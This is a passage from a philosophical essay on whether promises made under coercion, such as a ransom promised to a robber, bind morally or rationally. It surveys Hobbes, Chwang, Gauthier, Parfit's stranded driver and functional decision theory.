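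On this account the traveller has a reason to pay that he cannot remove by himself, but he may be fully justified in keeping his money. This supports Hobbes only in part. Gilbert thinks that captives who pledge obedience to a conqueror thereby acquire a reason to obey, and she criticises the philosopher David Schmidtz for denying this. But she doesn't say how strong the reason is. If the robber has no moral claim and the traveller is permitted to break the agreement, the remaining obligation may do little more than explain why it sounds natural to say that he broke his word.

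Katherine Hawley takes nearly the opposite view in *Coercion and Lies* (2017). She classes coerced promises as pseudo-promises, which lack the usual normative significance of real ones.

### Chwang: promising exists so that people can bind themselves

Eric Chwang accepts Gilbert's argument that people can make promises under coercion, but argues in *On Coerced Promises* (2011) that these promises have no moral force, meaning that they add no moral reason to the reasons the promiser already had. His main example is almost the same as Hobbes's. A mugger finds that his victim has no cash and threatens to kill her unless she promises to post him some the next day. He is about to leave the country for good, so he won't be able to threaten her when the money is due.

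Chwang argues that people value promising because it lets them take on obligations by choice, as when someone promises to help a friend move house. The mugger imposes the obligation on his victim, so treating her promise as binding would defeat the purpose of promising. Chwang compares promising with consent. If a parent forces a child to agree to a tonsillectomy, the surgeon may still have good reasons to operate, but the child's agreement is not one of them.

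Some people might say instead that every promise has moral force, but that the wrong of coercion usually outweighs it. Chwang tests this with a boy, Johnny, who has trampled another child's sandcastle. His mother threatens to shoot him unless he promises to apologise. Chwang thinks that if Johnny promises and then refuses to apologise, he does a further wrong by not apologising, but no additional wrong by breaking his promise. This is incompatible with Smith's view that the traveller always incurs some dishonour.

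Chwang and Gilbert disagree less than they appear to, because Chwang's claim is about moral force and the obligation Gilbert describes is not a moral one. But Chwang also says that once the threat has gone, the victim typically has no good reason of any kind to pay, while Gilbert thinks the agreement itself is a reason.

Chwang draws a distinction missing from Hume's argument. He calls a promise coerced when another person's threat produces it, and merely forced when circumstances do. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar may promise to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for orange juice today, and that promise binds. The wounded man's promise to the surgeon is of the same kind. Chwang leaves open what happens if the shopkeeper sees the customer's condition and raises the price.

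The inference from the purpose of promising is the weak point, because the traveller might want the power to bind himself more than anyone else does, since it could save his life. Chwang considers a legal version of this objection and answers that courts might enforce some coerced promises to protect victims, even if the promises had no moral force. But a traveller held on an empty road has no court, and a moral obligation may be the only security he can offer. Chwang can still reply that the traveller did not choose to need it. The wounded man did not choose his position either, so the argument has to depend on the robber's wrongdoing and not just on the lack of choice.

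### Surrender

Surrender in war is the hardest case for Chwang. A winning army threatens to annihilate a losing one unless it promises to lay down its arms for good. Many people think the losers must keep that promise. Chwang reports that John Deigh, in *Promises under Fire* (2002), defended surrender as the only type of coerced promise with moral force.

Chwang answers first that most surrenders are not really promises. The victors keep their weapons, so the defeated obey because the threat continues. This argument fits an occupied country better than a released prisoner. Armies have often freed prisoners on parole, meaning on their word not to fight again, and a captor who does this gives up his immediate hold on them.

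For these cases Chwang relies on a dilemma. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off. If the winners have no right to annihilate the losers, their demand is a threat and the promise has no moral force. Chwang imagines French citizens under Nazi occupation debating whether to resist. If one objects that France promised not to fight, another can reply that Germany obtained the promise by a wrongful threat. If the winners do have the right to go on fighting, they are offering the losers something better than the losers could demand. That promise binds, but Chwang says it was not coerced.

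Whether a surrender counts as a threat or an offer depends on the baseline used to judge it. Robert Nozick, whose article on coercion Chwang uses, distinguished what would otherwise happen to a person from what ought to happen to him. Chwang admits that nearly every surrender is an offer when measured against what would otherwise happen, because the victors would have gone on killing. He says that his argument works with either baseline, and every surrender does come out as a threat or an offer on both, but the choice of baseline decides which surrenders bind. If the baseline is what would otherwise happen, France's promise would bind, and so would the traveller's promise to a robber who had already decided to kill him. To release them both, Chwang has to measure against what ought to happen.

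Hobbes can use this test to support his own view. He thinks a captor in the state of nature has a right to kill, so a captor who takes a ransom instead is making an offer, and the promise binds by Chwang's standard. Inside a state the thief has no such right, so he is making a threat. Chwang and Hobbes therefore disagree, as Locke and Hobbes did, about what one person may do to another when there is no government, but they need not disagree about promising in the state of nature.

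Chwang also considers a losing side that raises a white flag before anyone has demanded surrender. Deigh had stressed the moral importance of such signs, and it seems dishonourable to raise the flag and then attack when the enemy relaxes. Chwang replies that an army can coerce without an explicit demand if its enemy can see that it will keep fighting until one side surrenders or dies. He grants that the flag seems more binding when the winners are fighting justly, but in that case he counts the surrender as an accepted offer.

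This implies that soldiers on the just side break no binding promise if they pretend to surrender and then shoot their captors. One can accept that and still condemn them, because other soldiers will die if armies stop trusting white flags. The economist David Friedman argues similarly in *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?* that if peace treaties had no force because they are signed under duress, it would be hard to end a war without annihilating the loser. Chwang treats such effects as reasons to honor a surrender that are separate from the promise. Hume would not separate them, because he thinks promises bind because the public benefits from being able to rely on people's words. He can therefore explain surrender more easily, and can treat it differently from robbery without deciding which side had the right to fight.

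### What the robber's wrong does to the promise

In *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise* (2007), David Owens distinguishes two accounts of how wrongdoing like the robber's could invalidate a promise. He calls a promise invalid when breaking it does not wrong the person it was made to. On the fault account, duress invalidates a promise if the recipient acted wrongly in obtaining it. The injury account is narrower, because the recipient must have wronged the *promiser* in obtaining it.

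The two accounts differ in an example that Chwang uses for another purpose. Amber wants to offer Beatrice a job and forces a passer-by, Carrie, at gunpoint to deliver the contract. Beatrice knows this and freely accepts. Amber was at fault in how she obtained the promise, but she wronged Carrie, not Beatrice. Chwang thinks that Beatrice cannot back out on that ground alone, and the injury account implies the same. The robber wrongs the traveller who makes the promise, so on either account the traveller does not wrong the robber by keeping the money.

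Grotius thought that someone who promised brigands a ransom for a captive friend had to keep the promise, because the fear was not the promiser's own. But a kidnapper who uses a man's attachment to his friend to get money from him arguably wrongs both of them, and if so, the promise is invalid on the injury account.

Owens does not think all pressure has this effect. Chwang reports two of his examples, a child who promises to behave when a parent threatens punishment and a criminal who promises a judge to reform. Owens thinks both promises bind. Chwang applies his dilemma to these cases too. A parent who is entitled to impose ten minutes of quiet time makes the child an offer by proposing an apology instead, while a judge who threatened a shoplifter with execution would get a worthless promise.

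A promise could give the traveller a moral reason to pay even if it gives the robber no right to the money. Seana Shiffrin defends a position of this kind in her chapter *Duress and Moral Progress*. She agrees with the dominant view that a coercer acquires no right to performance, but thinks the promise can still change what the victim has reason to do if the victim *initiated* it. A promise the coercer dictated need not have this effect. She argues that even in terrible circumstances, someone who proposes terms creates valuable opportunities for moral progress. In *Promising Under Duress* (2019), Prince Saprai replies that she should have rejected the dominant view altogether. Shiffrin returned to promises under duress in *Back-Door Lies and Promising Under Coercion* (2020), where she answered essays by Owens and Rae Langton.

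Her distinction separates two cases that Hobbes and Chwang treat alike. Chwang's mugger dictates the promise, so the victim can ignore it. A traveller who thinks of the ransom himself and persuades the robber to accept it may have some reason to pay, even though the robber has no right to demand the money. But a robber could easily get around this distinction by cocking his pistol and waiting for the traveller to offer a ransom. Chwang's point about the white flag applies here too, since a threat can coerce even someone who speaks first.

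## Is it rational to pay after release? Gauthier, Parfit and the problem of threats

Even a promise with no moral force can save the traveller's life if the robber believes it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither man may be able to make the promise credible. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then threaten to expose him if he talked after his release. Schelling's prisoner promises only silence, whereas the thief in Hobbes's *Elements of Law* wanted both silence and money.

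Schelling writes about commitment, which means fixing one's conduct in advance so that others can rely on it. He points out that companies have a legal right to be sued, which helps them borrow because few people would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts. A captive who promises to pay after his release also needs a way to bind himself. In a footnote, though, Schelling adds that people who cannot make enforceable promises may be safer from extortion. A secret ballot stops a voter from selling his vote, and for the same reason it protects him from anyone who wants to force him to vote a certain way. Likewise, robbers have less reason to try to catch a traveller they wouldn't trust to pay later, though he is in great danger if they do catch him.

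### Parfit's stranded driver

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and that the only other driver there is a stranger. He promises her a large reward for a lift, but he cannot pay until he gets home. He is a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he won't pay. He therefore cannot promise convincingly, and he spends the night in the desert. He would have done better if he had been trustworthy.

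Parfit argues that people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. So as long as the man knows that he never acts against his own interests, he cannot decide to keep his word, even though that decision would get him home.

Later writers put the traveller's life at stake and called the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the traveller is dying, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that his life is worth 1,000 to him and the payment is 100. If the driver can predict perfectly whether he will pay, he ends up with 900 if he is someone who pays and 0 if he is not.

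The driver does not have to be so perceptive. If she judges people correctly with probability p, a payer can expect 900p and a non-payer 1,000(1 − p), because the non-payer gets a lift only when she misjudges him. It is better to be disposed to pay whenever p is above about 53%. The online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* also notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

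After his release, Hobbes's captive faces the same choice as the hitchhiker in the city. The other party has already done their part, and only the payment remains. This similarity is not evidence of influence. Parfit does not mention Hobbes when describing the desert, nor does Schelling when describing the kidnapper. The link between Hobbes and the philosopher David Gauthier is documented, since Gauthier reworked the reply to the Foole and cited his own essay on Hobbes's social contract as a basis for his later work on commitment.

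The cases also differ because the stranger in the desert, like Hume's surgeon and unlike his robber, did not create the danger.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit is discussing the self-interest theory, according to which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. On this theory, it would be rational for the stranded man to make himself trustworthy if he could. But when he later pays the reward, he acts irrationally, because paying is worse for him than keeping the money. Parfit thinks the theory can consistently imply both claims.

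Parfit defends this with a story he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens his safe. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. The owner expects the robber to kill the whole family whether or not he opens the safe, since they could describe the getaway car. He therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. When the robber tortures him, the owner begs him to continue. Threats no longer affect the owner, so the robber can only flee.

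Taking the drug was rational, and taking an antidote while the robber was in the house would have been irrational. But what the owner did under the drug's influence was clearly irrational. Parfit concludes that an act can be irrational even when it comes from a motive that was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. If he is right, paying a ransom is not rational merely because the captive had to become someone who pays ransoms.

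Unlike the drugged man, who has lost his judgment, the released captive can think clearly about whether to send the money. One could therefore accept Parfit's verdict on the drug and still think that a clear-headed person may have a reason to carry out a plan that saved his life. Gauthier tried to explain what that reason is.

### Gauthier on bargains made under coercion

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act that serves his interests best at the moment of acting. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would serve his interests better. Gauthier assumes that people can judge one another's dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. Constrained maximisers can then make beneficial agreements that nobody would offer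 to a straightforward maximiser. He concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, and that it is rational to act on that disposition. Parfit's story about the drug is a counterexample to the step from the disposition to the act.

A constrained maximiser would pay the stranger who rescued him in the desert, but he would not necessarily pay a robber. Gauthier limits the agreements that it is rational to keep by fixing the position from which people bargain. Under a condition he takes from Locke, nobody may bring to the bargain what he gained by making others worse off, unless he had to do so to avoid becoming worse off himself. Gauthier measures "worse off" against how a person would have fared in the other's absence. The stranger may charge for her help, since Parfit's driver would still be stuck in the desert without her. The robber violates the condition, because the traveller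 would have both his life and his money if they had never met.

Gauthier illustrates this with a society of masters and slaves. The masters force the slaves to work, which is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. Everyone would apparently gain if the masters stopped using force and the slaves agreed to go on serving voluntarily. Gauthier argues that the slaves would have no reason to keep this agreement once they were free, because it benefits them only in comparison with the masters' earlier violence. People willing to honour such agreements also give others a reason to use violence first and bargain afterwards. A ransom promise has the same form, because the robber gives up a threat he had no right to make and asks for payment in return. *Morals by Agreement* therefore seems to imply that the freed traveller should keep his money.

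### "Assure and Threaten"

Gauthier later changed his account of when it is rational to carry out a commitment. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from Hume's two farmers. In Gauthier's version, the narrator, whose crops ripen first, is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. He is also a poor liar. His neighbour will help him only if he can sincerely assure her that he will help in return, and he cannot do that if he believes it will be irrational to keep his word.

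Gauthier's solution is to judge whole courses of action. The narrator would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he cannot choose that combination, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and then help. Gauthier proposes that it is rational to carry out a commitment as long as doing so leaves a person better off than if he had never made it. The narrator passes this test, since sharing both harvests is better for him than harvesting alone.

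Gauthier had also defended nuclear deterrence, but he found that threats usually fail his new test. In his example, two neighbours maintain a lane together. One decides to stop, and the other, who would then have to maintain the lane alone, threatens to let it fall into ruin. The threat doesn't work. Carrying it out would be irrational, because he would have no usable lane, whereas if he had never made the threat he would at least have a lane that he maintained himself. A rational person who foresees this cannot sincerely make the threat.

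The test appears to favour paying a ransom. With the same numbers as before, a captive who promises and pays ends up with 900, while one who could not promise sincerely would be dead and have 0. This conflicts with what *Morals by Agreement* seems to imply, because the two works use different comparisons. The essay compares paying with never having made the promise, while the book compares it with never having met the robber, which would have left the traveller with the full 1,000. The conflict is an inference from Gauthier's general principles. His examples in the essay concern farmers and deterrence, and he uses the word "assurance" to avoid the moral associations of promising.

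Gauthier's account of threats also applies to the robber. Suppose that killing the traveller would bring the robber no benefit and might get him hanged. If the traveller refused to promise anything, it would be irrational for the robber to carry out his threat. A fully rational robber therefore could not sincerely make the threat, and the traveller could safely refuse. But if the robber wants to silence a witness, he may be better off killing the traveller than letting him go. Gauthier's argument then doesn't protect the traveller, because it covers only threats that would leave the robber worse off if he carried them out.

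### MacIntosh's criticism

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, Duncan MacIntosh (2013) argues that Gauthier's test doesn't support keeping assurances either. Before the harvest, the narrator benefits from intending to return his neighbour's help. Once she has helped him, he benefits from dropping that intention and forming a new one. The theory permits this, because his underlying desires have not changed and he still judges intentions by them. The neighbour can foresee this, so she will not help. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and it is at least as serious for ransoms, because the captive needs the intention to pay only until the captor lets him go.

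Gauthier replied in correspondence that a person whose commitments would lapse in this way does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but objects that Gauthier has not described a way of deliberating that would avoid the problem.

MacIntosh also objects to Gauthier's treatment of threats. A state that cannot threaten retaliation avoids the small risk of having to carry out a disastrous threat, but it may make an attack certain. He adds that the theory leads to conflicting advice. Suppose someone could protect himself from attack by having others brainwash him into wanting revenge. Under the theory, he should arrange this because it is advantageous, but he also should not, because it would give him an intention that the theory counts as irrational.

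MacIntosh himself proposes that people should change what they want. When a promise can benefit someone only if he will later keep it, he should come to care more about keeping promises than about his original goals. Paying then serves the desires he has at the time, so no reversion problem arises. A captive who managed this would have something like the pride in not needing to break one's word that Hobbes thought too rare to count on. Probably few people could acquire it at gunpoint. The proposal also gives a captive no reason to pay unless he has already changed in this way.

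### Does paying invite robbery?

The discussion so far assumes that the captive has already been caught, but a traveller's reputation may also affect how often robbers attack him, as Schelling's footnote suggests. Suppose that robbers seize a known refuser on 1% of his journeys and kill him when he will not promise a ransom. If his life is worth 1,000, his expected loss is 10 per journey. A known payer loses only the ransom of 100, but robbers have more reason to seize him. If they do so on 5% of his journeys, his expected loss is 5, half the refuser's. If they do so on 20%, it is 20, twice the refuser's. With these figures, paying is the better policy only if it raises the risk of capture less than tenfold.

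The limit is tenfold because the life is worth ten times the ransom. If robbers learn that a man will pay 500, paying is the better policy only while it less than doubles the risk. The limit also falls if robbers let some refusers go. If they killed only half, a refuser's expected loss would be 5 and the limit would be fivefold. These figures depend on how dangerous the road is and how the robbers behave, so we cannot derive them from a general argument about rationality.

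Chwang makes the same point against the idea that enforcing coerced promises would protect victims. A mugger who finds his victim has no cash might walk away if he knew a promise was worthless. If courts enforced coerced promises only in the gravest cases, muggers would have a reason to make their threats graver. Chwang compares this with the argument for never negotiating over hostages, which is that a rule without exceptions may work best even if negotiating would sometimes have turned out well. The Roman senate reasoned similarly when it refused to ransom Hannibal's prisoners.

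This supports a public rule better than it supports an individual's refusal. Robbers rarely know whom they are stopping, so they go by how travellers generally behave. A man who refuses to promise anything at gunpoint bears all the risk himself, while everyone who uses the road benefits. A man who does promise gains by keeping the money once he is released, but if the robber then stops trusting promises, the next captive may suffer for it, as Hobbes warned.

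Gauthier also considers policies in his 1994 essay. A firm may rationally punish a competitor for cutting prices, even at a loss, if it has gained more from its reputation for doing so. He suggests that the rational response to people who make threats may be "a policy of threat resistance". But he excludes any policy that could require someone to bring disaster on himself, because a person who had to carry it out would then be worse off than if he had never adopted it. This seems to exclude a policy of refusing every ransom, since a traveller who sticks to it at gunpoint dies. If so, Gauthier's traveller could not sincerely adopt the policy even where it has the lower expected loss.

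### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion that Gauthier avoids. In causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. In evidential decision theory, she chooses the act she would most like to learn she had performed. Both theories imply that the hitchhiker should keep his money once he is in the city, so the driver, predicting this, leaves him in the desert. In functional decision theory, an agent asks which *output of her decision procedure* would have the best results, including results that come about because other people predicted that output. The driver's prediction depends on how the hitchhiker would reason in the city, so the prediction and the choice match, just as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. A hitchhiker who follows this theory therefore pays, because "pay" is the output that gets him rescued.

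The same rule can imply refusing a blackmailer. A driver who predicts that someone will not pay withholds a benefit from him, but a blackmailer who predicts the same has nothing to gain from a threat and leaves him alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory resist extortion for this kind of reason. However, the blackmail letter they analyse in detail is not really a threat. The blackmailer says he has sent it only if either the recipient's house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay. The letter has no effect on the termites, so causal decision theory also implies that she should refuse. We can therefore learn little from this example about a robber who will do harm if his victim refuses.

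In the example of the road, the theory would imply that the traveller should pay the ransom if paying raises the risk of capture to 5%, but refuse if it raises the risk to 20%, even when a robber is already pointing a gun at him. Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result when they advise an agent to leave $1,000 on the table even though she can see that the million she hoped to win by leaving it is already there. But if robbers attack everyone regardless of reputation, refusing deters nobody, and the traveller should promise the ransom and pay it.

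*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens predicting how someone will decide to judging him by his reputation. If only reputation matters, a traveller who uses the road every month doesn't need functional decision theory, because causal decision theory already considers how his choice today will affect what robbers do to him later. The two theories disagree about a traveller on his last journey.

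Causal decision theorists have a standard objection to this reasoning. As Yudkowsky and Soares report, James Joyce argued in 1999 that when a predictor rewards people for giving up free money, the situation simply rewards irrationality. On this view the freed captive should keep the ransom, and it was his bad luck to meet a captor who spares only those who would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they will do, not for how they reason, so anyone can get the reward by acting accordingly. Parfit could agree that payers do better and still deny that this makes paying rational.

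Yudkowsky and Soares admit another difficulty. Their agent has to consider what would follow if her decision procedure gave an answer that it logically cannot give. They say nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the main drawback of their theory. The verdict on ransoms depends on how robbers would have behaved if the traveller's reasoning had reached a different conclusion, which is a question of this kind.

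### Can a threatened person promise sincerely?

The case for paying assumes that the captor can tell who will pay. Chwang doubts this, and also asks whether a rational captive could intend to pay. He compares the mugger's victim to the person in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a rich man will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before you need to drink anything. Kavka thought that a rational person would not drink the toxin, and therefore could not intend to. Gauthier thinks that a rational person would form the intention and then drink it. Chwang does not take sides, but he notes that if Kavka is right, a rational victim who expects to have no reason to pay cannot sincerely promise to pay.

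Chwang also doubts, independently of the puzzle, that a coerced promise is good evidence of the victim's intentions. If someone stops you in the street and asks you to send money to Oxfam, your promise is some evidence that you mean to send it. A victim at gunpoint will say "I promise" whether she means it or not, so her promise gives the mugger almost no evidence that she means to keep it. Offers can also tempt people into insincere promises, but most people care more about their reputation with employers than with muggers. Chwang concludes that relying on a coerced promise is usually irrational, although a mugger may still benefit from asking for one, since asking takes little effort and the victim may think she has to keep her word.

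He allows an exception for victims who are very bad at bluffing. If a woman has a facial tic whenever she lies, a mugger can make her promise and watch her face. Parfit gave his stranded driver the same weakness. Without it, the stranger would have had no better evidence that the driver was sincere than a mugger usually has about a victim.
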